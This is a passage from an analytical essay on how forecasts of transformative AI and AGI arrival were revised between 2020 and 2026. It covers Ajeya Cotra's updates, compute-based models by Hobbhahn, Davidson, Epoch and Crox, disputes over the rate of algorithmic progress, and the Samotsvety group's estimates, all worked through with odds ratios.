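| 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |

Cotra worked out the figure for 2036 herself:

(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

Her forecasts imply that she considered what she had seen and thought since 2020 three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050, the same calculation gives (0.60 / 0.40) ÷ (0.50 / 0.50), or 1.5. Her median moved ten years earlier, but her probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%. Most of the change was in how long before mid-century she expected it. In her 2020 forecast, the probability climbed from 10% to 60% over about 32 years, from 2032 to 2064, while in her 2022 forecast the same climb took 24 years, from 2026 to 2050.

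The ratio for 2036 depends somewhat on the starting point. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the 2020 report's best guess as 18% by 2036, which would lower the ratio to about 2.5. But two years without transformative AI should have slightly reduced the original probability, which would raise the ratio. A ratio between 2.5 and 3.5 seems fair. The 2020 report also included a conservative estimate of 2% by 2036 and an aggressive one of 45%. Her new 35% was still within that range, and well over halfway from her best guess to her aggressive estimate.

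The ratio for 2050 is less reliable. Readers who commented on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noticed that Cotra's probability rises at a strangely uneven pace. It rises by just over one percentage point a year between 2026 and 2030, by more than three a year over the following decade, and then by only one a year in the 2040s. She would give transformative AI a 23% chance of arriving in the next four years if it hadn't arrived by 2036, but only a 20% chance in the next ten if it hadn't arrived by 2040.

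Cotra conceded that the numbers would shift if she thought about them more, but defended the general shape. She argued that spending on training runs was rising fast from a low base and couldn't keep growing at that rate. If the growth slowed before transformative AI arrived, each further year would add less compute and so less probability. A commenter replied that this works only if she is confident that the slowdown will come right around 2040, because uncertainty about its timing would smooth the drop.

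This greatly affects the size of the revision. If the yearly chance implied for 2036 to 2040 had continued after 2040, her probability by 2050 would have been 74%, and the odds ratio nearly 3, about the same as for 2036. The odds ratio of 1.5 for 2050 depends on the part of her forecast that readers found hardest to believe. Some slowdown is reasonable, though, so the right figure is probably between 1.5 and 3.

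### Her seven reasons

Cotra listed her reasons for the earlier date roughly in order of importance. They fall into three kinds:

| Kind | Reasons |
|---|---|
| New arguments | A lower bar for transformative AI; less need for long-horizon training; a "GPT-N" anchor; feedback from investment |
| New observations | Continued scaling; surprising benchmark results |
| Corrected error | Compute per dollar in 2020 |

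Cotra lowered her bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because it would quickly help build the rest. For example, if an AI scientist is ten years away at the current pace, the arrival of AI that speeds up the field tenfold would cut that to one year.

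The target is formally the same, but she now thinks it takes less to reach it. That view assumes that researchers' labour is what limits AI progress. One commenter objected that computing power is often the limit. The record scores on MATH and MMLU that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple techniques and a huge amount of compute. If the commenter is right, ten times as much labour would speed up progress by much less than tenfold, and the lower requirement would bring the date forward by less than her example suggests.

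**Less need for long-horizon training.** People can learn a new skill from little experience, and in 2020 Cotra thought a transformative model would probably need to do the same. Training this ability seemed to require data points that each lasted as long as a person takes to learn a skill, which raised her median horizon to several hours. She had since seen little sign that such training would need only modest compute. GPT-3 could pick up a translation task from two examples, but its training had already covered both languages, so the examples only showed which task to do.

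She changed her mind about whether the first transformative systems would need the ability at all. If their main job is to speed up AI research, they can do tasks close to those they were trained on. There is plenty of code to learn from, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. Going from a horizon of three hours to one second cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 10,000, which would move the forecast ten years earlier at the growth rates in her model. She shifted only some of her probability towards short horizons, so the actual effect was smaller, but no other item on the list could move the forecast as much.

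Cotra now added a "GPT-N" anchor, giving significant weight to the possibility that developers could simply scale up language models to roughly the size of a brain, with relatively little extra training. The short-horizon anchor had assumed an average horizon of about 32 seconds, whereas a pure language model's horizon is about one second. In that scenario, the training requirement is therefore about thirty times lower, which brings the forecast date forward by nearly four years. She had thought of this possibility in 2020 but hadn't modelled it separately.

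The 2020 model extended past trends in hardware and algorithms at a fixed rate. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised her on several of these points, argued that the model should instead make progress depend on how much people invest in it. Profitable AI products would attract more research spending, and AI systems could take over some of the research before they became transformative. Both would make progress faster than the old trends implied.

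**Continued scaling.** Scaling continued to improve deep learning between 2020 and 2022, as Cotra had expected. She had already put an 80% chance on the premise that scaling up 2020 methods would eventually work. Becoming certain of it would have raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to only about 19%, even assuming that early transformative AI was impossible without it.

**Surprising benchmark results.** Cotra hadn't been tracking particular capabilities, and a model based on brain computation was little help in predicting them. To illustrate the difficulty, she asked how good a mouse would be at coding if breeders had selected mice for it for millennia. She would have deferred to professional forecasters on when particular capabilities would arrive, but they had just badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. She counted this as a reason for an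 earlier date, but was very unsure how much weight to give it and said it might deserve more than she gave it.

The 2020 report assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations. Three corrections, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times, raised that nearly tenfold. They change the starting point but not the rate of improvement, so they bring the whole forecast forward by about two and a half years. Cotra listed this change last, but it is the easiest to verify and would account for a quarter of the ten-year move by itself.

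As a commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out, none of her seven reasons for moving the forecast earlier was faster algorithmic progress, although that was the model's largest error. She thought her reasons for moving it later were much weaker. One was DeepMind's Chinchilla result, which implied that the data needed should grow at the same rate as the number of parameters. The 2020 report had assumed that it grows more slowly (α = 0.8).

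Her method sets the size of the model based on the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs, and that estimate had now risen. A commenter found this baffling, because a discovery that makes training more efficient should never delay progress when developers can keep using the old recipe. Cotra's reasoning is consistent with her model, but the commenter had a point about actual AI development. Chinchilla did better than a larger model trained with the same compute, which is a reason to doubt that the brain is a good guide to how many parameters are necessary.

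### Thinking as evidence

Most of the revision came from arguments, nearly all of which Cotra could in principle have found in 2020. She had already written in her 2020 report that short-horizon models could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, and gave code completion as an example. She said her views had changed gradually and that no sharp change had prompted the post.

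That rules out ChatGPT as a cause, and it probably would not have surprised her much anyway, because she had expected such products sooner. In August 2022 she was puzzled that companies hadn't commercialised language models more vigorously. She had expected assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that people found more exciting than those on offer. Fifteen months later she said that 2023 had brought the kind of products she had naively imagined for 2021.

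Arguments are harder to weigh as evidence than events are. When someone finds four good arguments for an earlier date, the likelihood ratio depends on how likely they were to find such arguments even if the date was far off. Someone who talks mainly to people who expect AI soon will hear many such arguments whether or not AI is close.

Cotra raised this problem herself. Most of her social circle had short timelines, and over two years she constantly heard that her dates were too late. She rarely heard that they were too early, though most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said so. She noticed that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been. She spent most of her time imagining worlds where AI moved fast. An early date also made her career choices, and those of many of her friends, look better.

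She also described a bias in the other direction, "sluggish updating incentives", which she thought was the most important reason she might not be moving *enough*. A large revision makes people doubt the forecaster's earlier judgement, while a small one leaves open the chance that the original view will turn out right.

The two biases are difficult to tell apart from the outside, since both are consistent with her moving her forecast earlier. But if social pressure had carried her too far, later evidence should have pushed her forecast back toward later dates, whereas if she had held back to protect her reputation, her forecast should have kept moving earlier.

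Critics of Open Philanthropy argued in 2025 over whether it had been wrong to let the 2020 forecast guide its actions. If the organisation depended on the forecast, a big revision would have been more embarrassing, which would have strengthened the incentive to revise it slowly. But Cotra said in 2022 that the new date hardly affected grants, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI risk and was short of people to find and evaluate grants.

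### November 2023: 4, 13 and 40 years

Cotra's next published median was for a different milestone. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka hosted a three-hour written discussion between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. He asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

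Thirteen years from late 2023 is about 2036, but that can't be read as a four-year revision from 2040 because the two forecasts are about different events. Replacing 99% of remote jobs is a higher bar than automating most AI research, which Cotra thought sufficient for transformative AI, and this would make the new date later. The new question was also about capability, which can come well before any effect on economic growth, and this would make the date earlier. Cotra didn't say how large she thought either effect was.

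She said the most important change since 2020 was that a large language model with short-horizon training "plus tinkering" now looked like the default route to transformative AI, rather than one of several possibilities. She named Kokotajlo among a small group whose views in 2020 had been more correct than hers about how people would build transformative AI and how quickly progress would come.

Kokotajlo's main disagreement with the 2020 model was about the horizon length. He thought developers could train a model on 100 trillion one-second data points and then add 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. The long tasks total as many seconds as the short data points, so adding them only doubles the training compute. If all 100 trillion data points had to be a million seconds long, training would take a million times as much compute as it would with one-second data points alone.

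Cotra agreed with much of this but expected more delay. Language models were still poor at learning new things during use and behaved erratically on strange inputs. She had also repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive lab results would become valuable products. She gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs would arrive within three or four years, while companies could still increase training compute just by spending more. After that, growth would depend on building more chip factories. Kokotajlo's probability was about twice as high. The gap between 25% and 50% is an odds ratio of 3, so two people who knew the field well and shared a model and evidence disagreed by as much as Cotra had revised her 2036 forecast in two years.

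Erdil said he would roughly agree with Cotra if the compute models were right. But he gave only a 50% chance that they captured most of what mattered, and saw no other clear path to AGI if they didn't. He was struck that GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe, even though its training data might well have included the game's complete solution. He also thought a forecast should allow for unexpected delays in proportion to its length, whereas Kokotajlo would add about three years.

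Some of Erdil's expectations have already failed. In the scenario he considered typical, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after five years, and individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year after ten. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and by that December the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.5 billion, according to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog. These results are evidence against his forecast for the first few years, but they are less informative about the three decades he expected to follow.

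### 2025 and 2026: probabilities without a median

Cotra's more recent forecasts have mostly been about the near future. In December 2024 she registered predictions for 2025, which offer a small check on whether she still updates too slowly. She predicted higher scores than AI systems achieved on nearly every benchmark, but her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. If she were generally underestimating AI progress, she should have been too low on both.

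In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Her test was whether the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff with its progress slowing by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field. She gave no new median for transformative AI.

Her 2022 forecast had also included a 10% chance by 2026, but for transformative AI. Although the figure is the same, the forecast changed considerably. If the earlier 10% was spread evenly up to the end of 2026, only 2% or 3% should have remained for the final year. Part of the difference is that automating AI research is easier than transforming the world, but her 2022 argument implied that the transformation should quickly follow the automation.

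A month later she decided that one of her January forecasts was already much too conservative. She had predicted that by December AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In February the evaluator METR, where she now worked, put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error (5 to 66 hours). In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

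She kept her forecast for automated AI research at 10%. Other forecasters had told her that it seemed a bit high, but the new results persuaded her that it was about right. She still thought AI was worse than people at the judgement and creativity that research also requires, so a fourfold increase in the length of software tasks AI could complete didn't necessarily mean a similar improvement in research. But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out automation soon, and she thought it was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

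That February, she told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there was a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world would differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. This is a far larger change than the one she had forecast in 2020, when she gave even odds of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2050. She gave no probability for the larger change, so nobody can calculate an odds ratio.

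## Compute models recalculated with measured growth rates

A compute model starts with the gap between the largest training run so far and the run that would produce a transformative system. It divides that gap by the yearly growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress (the yearly fall in the compute that a fixed level of performance requires). In 2022 Cotra mostly reduced her estimate of the gap and did not change the rate of algorithmic progress. Other modellers reworked her forecast in 2022 and 2023, and their choices show how much of the measured growth well-informed people included in their forecasts at the time.

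### Hobbhahn's new inputs

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, kept Cotra's model and replaced the inputs he found implausible:

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's operations per second, relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute required | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
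| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Weight on the evolution and genome anchors together | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Hobbhahn thought a transformative model could need less computation than a brain, because a developer can give it more data than a person learns from and train many copies in parallel. In Cotra's formula, a smaller model also needs fewer data points, so shrinking it about 30-fold cuts the training compute about 500-fold. At her growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that alone saves nearly seven years.

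He also argued that language models were improving faster than the image classifiers Cotra had based her estimate on. His best guess was that better algorithms cut the compute requirement by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 each year, while Cotra's range is equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4. His figure was closer to the factor of 3 that researchers reported in 2024, but still well below it.

His personal median was 2041, five years later than his recalculated model's, to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model left out. In December 2023 he added a note that his median for AGI was now 2030 or earlier, and that even his aggressive version looked too cautious. He credited Daniel Kokotajlo's arguments for several of his changes of mind. He also withdrew his only reason for a later date, that hardware progress would slow. He had measured chips at a numerical precision that AI developers no longer used,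 and at the lower precisions they used instead, hardware was improving faster than Moore's law.

He revised his forecast more than Cotra revised hers. A straight line between two points of his 2022 forecast (10% by 2028 and 50% by 2041) gives about 16% by 2030. Going from 16% to at least 50% multiplies the odds by 5 or more. Part of that increase comes from a change of target, because the 2022 figures were for transformative AI rather than AGI, and by late 2023 he said he was confused about when transformative AI would follow AGI.

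### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy turned Carl Shulman's objection to the 2020 model into equations, so that progress in hardware and algorithms depends on how much research people and AI systems do. The quantity that has to grow is:

effective compute of the largest training run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the quality of the training algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that a training run of 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms would produce AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and a run of 10³² would produce AI that could do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. The simulation moves forward in small steps, calculating at each one the size of the largest run, the share of tasks that AI can do at that size, and how much faster research goes as a result. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors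 "wake up" and spending accelerates.

If AI can do a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1−*x*). Running very large numbers of AI systems on the automated tasks increases output further, until the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck. Davidson guessed that this limits the total multiplier to 1/(1−*x*)³. Automating 20% of the tasks would therefore multiply output by 1.25 to 2, and automating half would multiply it by 2 to 8.

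Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The median year for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 in the biological anchors model with the same distribution of training requirements. In a comparison of single best-guess runs, AI's help with research and the wider economy moved the date about six years earlier, and faster growth in spending moved it about two years earlier. Other changes made it slightly later.

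The ten-year difference between 2053 and 2043 comes from adding a feedback loop to the model, with almost no contribution from new measurements of growth. No forecaster changed their mind by that amount, so it isn't a revision in the sense used for Cotra. For algorithmic progress, Davidson deliberately kept Cotra's cautious assumption that software quality doubles every 2.5 years, even though most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. He added that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

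### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, also from 2023, does without the brain. It uses a framework by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that starts from the scaling law DeepMind's researchers fitted for Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of word fragments in the training data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The closer a model's loss comes to *E*, the more text a judge must read to reliably tell its writing from a human expert's. Epoch's researchers treated AI as transformative once that amount was comparable to the length of a scientific paper or greater. Their 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 word fragments, and an average paper has about 5,600. They also guessed that a human judge needs about 50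 times as much text as a perfect one, which makes the standard easier to meet. They called this perhaps the most subjective of their inputs.

The result is roughly an upper limit on the compute required, because someone may find a way to produce good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people's writing. Epoch therefore shifted the distribution towards lower values.

Epoch extrapolated growth rates from published measurements. It started with a 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress in image recognition, a factor of about 2.5 a year, and adjusted it using a poll of its staff. In October 2023 it raised its estimates of algorithmic progress and of the growth in training spending. The model's default settings then gave a median of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57% chance by 2030.

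Epoch warned that these figures weren't its researchers' overall views. Ege Erdil's median of 40 years for remote work came only a few weeks later. But in 2023, anyone willing to extrapolate measured growth could use the model to get a date around 2030.

### Crox's check

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with growth rates Epoch had since measured. According to Astral Codex Ten, he found that effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. Both had been close on spending and the price of compute, but they had left out the lengthening of training runs and had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the measured rate was 200%.

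A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that effective compute had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from 2020, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time required is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

At 3.6 times a year, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes 12/0.556, or about 22 years, which leads to 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 12/1.029, or about 12 years, which leads to 2032. These dates are illustrations, not outputs of either model. Both models spread the compute requirement over a huge range and slow spending growth as spending nears a limit, and Davidson's also includes AI's contribution to research.

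The figure of 3.6 may even overstate the growth rate that the old forecasts assumed. Crox compared yearly growth factors of about 2.5 and about 12, and Cotra's three trends also imply a long-run factor of 2.5. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which leads to 2050, Cotra's published median.

Crox got 2030 from Davidson's model by changing both the growth rates and the compute needed for full automation, though Astral Codex Ten attributes the date to Epoch's numbers. He started from a single best-guess run of the model, which reached full automation in 2040. The measured growth rates alone brought this forward to late 2034. He then estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute full automation would take. This cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².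 With both changes the model gave late 2028, and 2030 was the average over his central, aggressive and conservative scenarios.

The growth rates rest on data from many training runs, but the 2.5% is a judgement that Crox admitted was hard to ground in evidence. He supported it by citing interviews with AI researchers and a METR benchmark on which AI systems matched people given about four hours per task. This judgement alone moved the model's date by eight years, more than the measured growth did.

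### What forecasters could have known in 2022 and 2023

The measurement of a threefold yearly gain in language models appeared only in 2024, so nobody can fault a 2022 forecast for missing it. But there were earlier measurements of image recognition. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, cited two of them, an OpenAI estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months and a more recent one from Epoch of just 10 months. He thought progress in language models was, if anything, faster. Putting each measurement into the same twelve-order illustration, and leaving the other trends as the modellers assumed them, gives:

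| Source of the rate of algorithmic progress | Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Years required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's assumption | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Image recognition, published in 2020 | 1.7 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Image recognition, published in 2022 | 2.3 times | 6.4 times | 15 |
| Language models, published in 2024 | 3.0 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
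| The same, with measured growth in physical compute | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

A modeller could therefore have found about seven of the ten years at the start of 2023, and four of them when Cotra wrote her report. The 2020 measurement was her main source, but she deliberately chose a slower rate because large groups of researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, which nobody could do for a transformative system that didn't exist yet. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that many readers would want to change the figure.

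The slow rate was a defensible choice in 2020, when there was one main source for a faster rate and a sensible reason to distrust it. It was harder to defend by early 2023. Epoch had measured a faster rate, Chinchilla had shown that developers could get much more out of the same compute, and results had far exceeded the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest. Davidson kept the slow rate anyway, though he published the faster measurements and estimated how they would change his date. In the report itself, he even relied on software "already doubling roughly once per year" to argue that superintelligence would quickly follow AGI.

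By September 2023 Davidson had revised his view further. In a talk published as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (Davidson, 2024), he guessed that software, including better algorithms, data, prompting and tools, had driven about half of all AI progress over the previous five years. If physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, an equal contribution from software means another factor of 3.6 a year, which is close to the later measurements and nearly three times the factor in his model.

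All this suggests that forecasters underreacted. The best-known revisions of 2022 and 2023 included new arguments about what AI would have to do, but mostly left out published evidence about how fast its inputs were growing. The strength of this conclusion depends on whether the later measurements are right.

### The dispute over algorithmic progress

In 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the available estimates, including its own, and found error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch's best guess was a factor of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, counting the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text.

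The estimates vary partly because the data are poor. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train their models, and the benchmarks researchers use to measure progress soon become too easy to separate good models from better ones. The statistical methods also rely on assumptions. Epoch's 2024 estimate, for example, assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

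The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It traces how the smallest amount of compute used to reach each score on a combined index of benchmarks fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement was 60. In the discussion below the paper, the author accepted that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks and that test questions may have leaked into their training data. Both would make the estimate too high.

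"Catch-up" progress is also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Once a company has built a powerful model, others can train a small model on its answers and nearly match it with a fraction of the compute. The compute needed to match existing models therefore falls very quickly, but this training doesn't by itself produce a better model than the original. An AGI forecast requires an estimate of how fast algorithms improve the best models.

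At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that the core learning algorithm improved less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026, excluding the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. That is about 30% a year, the rate that Cotra and Davidson assumed. According to the post, most of Epoch's faster trend is an artefact of the calculation method.

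Its argument is that some inventions become more valuable as models grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch's review, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extended to 10²³ operations, the trend gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the Transformer and the correction that Chinchilla made to the balance of model size and data. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built larger models, Epoch's method would still have recorded rapid algorithmic progress every year. (The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure of 20,000 depends on a very long extrapolation.)

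Estimates of algorithmic progress depend as much on what counts as an algorithm as on how progress is measured. In early 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later a small open model called nanochat matched its results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the code to the hardware and 8 from better training data. Progress was about 26% a year if only the learning algorithms are counted, and about 93% a year if everything except hardware prices is included.

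The broad count is more useful for forecasting AGI, because a saving affects the date equally whether it comes from an algorithm or from cleaner data. Cotra's 30% was therefore probably too low, even if the sceptics are right about algorithms in the narrow sense, but it is uncertain by how much. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, the twelve orders of magnitude in the illustration take 18 years if algorithmic progress contributes a further factor of 1.3 a year, 12 years if it contributes 3, and 8 years if it contributes 10. With a factor of 60, they take five years, ending in 2025. AGI didn't arrive then, so either that rate doesn't apply to the best models or AGI requires more than twelve orders of magnitude.

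The models multiply compute by algorithmic progress as though the two were independent, but algorithmic progress may depend on the scale of training. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took less than a tenth of the chip-hours of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's most effective techniques work best in large training runs. If that is true of algorithmic advances generally, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and effective compute would grow more slowly for both reasons.

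### A date that depends on 2030

A model whose answer moves from the 2040s to about 2030 when its inputs are corrected may be fragile rather than right. Forecasts made with this method have shifted widely before. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed his prediction to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the same approach and predicted the late 2020s.

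Faster growth in effective compute makes the forecast date less sensitive to the training requirement, which nobody can measure. A tenfold error in that requirement moved Cotra's date by two and a half years, but it moves the date by only one year when effective compute grows 10.7 times a year. Critics of biological anchors focused on how arbitrary the anchors were, yet at this growth rate a thousandfold error would move the date by only about three years.

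That holds only while the growth lasts. Epoch AI found that developers had lengthened their largest training runs by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worth the wait, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without the contribution from longer runs, growth falls from 10.7 times a year to 7.6. Crox expected spending to become a constraint around 2030, when the data centres for the next generation of models would cost close to a trillion dollars.

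If the growth in compute that remains before about 2030 is enough to meet the requirement, the models give a date near then, and fairly large errors in the anchors barely change it. If the requirement is a few orders of magnitude beyond that, meeting it could take decades. Epoch's Direct Approach, for example, has a median of 2029 but leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive after 2084 or not at all.

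The intermediate predictions are a better test of the recalculated date than its agreement with today's opinions, because the people who hold those opinions have seen the same growth figures. In Crox's aggressive scenario, AI could do every cognitive task by the end of 2026, which was too early. In his central scenario, AI can do half of all AI research tasks by the end of 2027 and practically all of them a year later.

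## The Samotsvety forecasters: two estimates a few months apart

The forecasting group Samotsvety doesn't use a single model. Its members weigh whatever they think relevant, and each writes down probabilities. A compute model's date, by contrast, can move by several years when one input is corrected. In September 2022 and again in January 2023, the group published an estimate of when AGI would arrive. ChatGPT launched between the two estimates, but the group also changed its definition of AGI, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

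### A record built on short questions

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started as a team on the forecasting platform INFER. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, they won its 2020 and 2021 seasons. In 2021 their relative score was −3.259 (lower is better), against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the platform's professional forecasters. They then invited others with strong records. Twelve members list Brier scores from another platform, Good Judgment Open. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, and theirs were 18% to 37% lower than the median forecaster's.

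This is good evidence of skill, but Samotsvety cautioned that most of the record comes from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Election forecasters soon find out how wrong they were, but nobody has had that feedback on a 20-year AGI forecast.

Samotsvety (2022) estimated that about five of the eleven forecasters had some AI expertise. Most had read or skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk from power-seeking AI. Lifland, who collected the forecasts, said he would defer to the group's aggregate on AI risk more than to superforecasters or AI researchers, but less than to individuals with good judgement who had spent far longer on the subject, such as Cotra.

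### Twice the odds by 2042

| | 9 September 2022 | 21 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 11 | 8 |
| AGI by 2030 | – | 31% |
| AGI by late 2042 | 32% | about 50% |
| AGI by 2050 | – | 63% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 81% |
| Average median date | – | 2041 |

The 2022 question asked about the next 20 years, which run to September 2042. The 2023 forecasters gave no figure for that date, but their median dates averaged 2041, so their probability for 2042 must have been roughly 50%. The odds ratio is then:

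(0.50 / 0.50) ÷ (0.32 / 0.68) = 2.1

Drawing straight lines between each forecaster's answers gives 53% or 54% instead, depending on the averaging method, and a ratio of up to 2.5. The four months without AGI should have lowered the original 32% by only about half a percentage point.

For 2100 the odds ratio is smaller, about 1.6. Of the probability the group gave to AGI arriving this century, 44% (32/73) fell before late 2042 in the September forecast and about 62% (50/81) in the January one. If the forecasters had only become more confident that AGI would arrive this century, and had raised the probability of every date in proportion, their probability for 2042 would have risen from 32% to about 36%. The other 14 points or so, most of the increase, came from moving probability to earlier dates.

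### The definition changed too

In 2022 the group answered a question from the FTX Foundation, which defined AGI as AI that powers a transformation as profound as the one we would see if cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The foundation's Future Fund explained the term with the same hypothetical in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*.

In January 2023 the group defined the arrival of AGI as the moment someone develops a system *capable* of passing a test it had adapted from a Metaculus question. In the test, judges talk to an AI and to human participants and try in good faith to identify the AI, while the humans try to show that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Those participants had to be people who answer knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult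 experts.

These are different events, and it isn't obvious which should come first. A system could pass the test and still change little, because it costs too much or because regulators restrict it. A system could also transform the economy for years while judges could still identify it by some harmless quirk. Samotsvety saw the second problem and told its forecasters to follow the intent of the definition rather than its exact wording.

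Such a change in definition can shift forecasts a lot. For 2070, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament that Hadshar analysed gave "advanced AI", which had to pass such a test, more than six times the odds they gave AGI, which was defined almost as the FTX Foundation defined it. The difference did not reflect any news about AI. If Samotsvety's members had been even half as sensitive to the wording, the new definition alone could have doubled their odds.

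They were probably less sensitive than that. In the September survey, the same eleven people also gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came first, compared with 73% for AGI without that assumption. That eight-point gap is modest, but it is as large as the whole rise in their estimate for AGI by 2100, which reached 81% in January. The group didn't list the new definition among its reasons for the change.

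### Eight forecasters, three averages

The January estimate is unusual because the group published every forecaster's answers without names:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
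| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

The mean of the forecasters' median dates is 2041, though six of the eight gave an earlier year. F8 and F9 raise the mean, which would be 2039 without F9. The median of the medians is 2038.

David Atkinson, who was adding the forecast to Epoch AI's review of AI timelines, got 2043. He fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and then combined the curves. His probability of AGI by 2050 (59%) is lower than the group's, and his probability by 2100 (89%) is higher. The choice of distribution probably explains much of the difference for 2100, because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, while F1 and F6 thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that AGI would never arrive because a catastrophe might come first.

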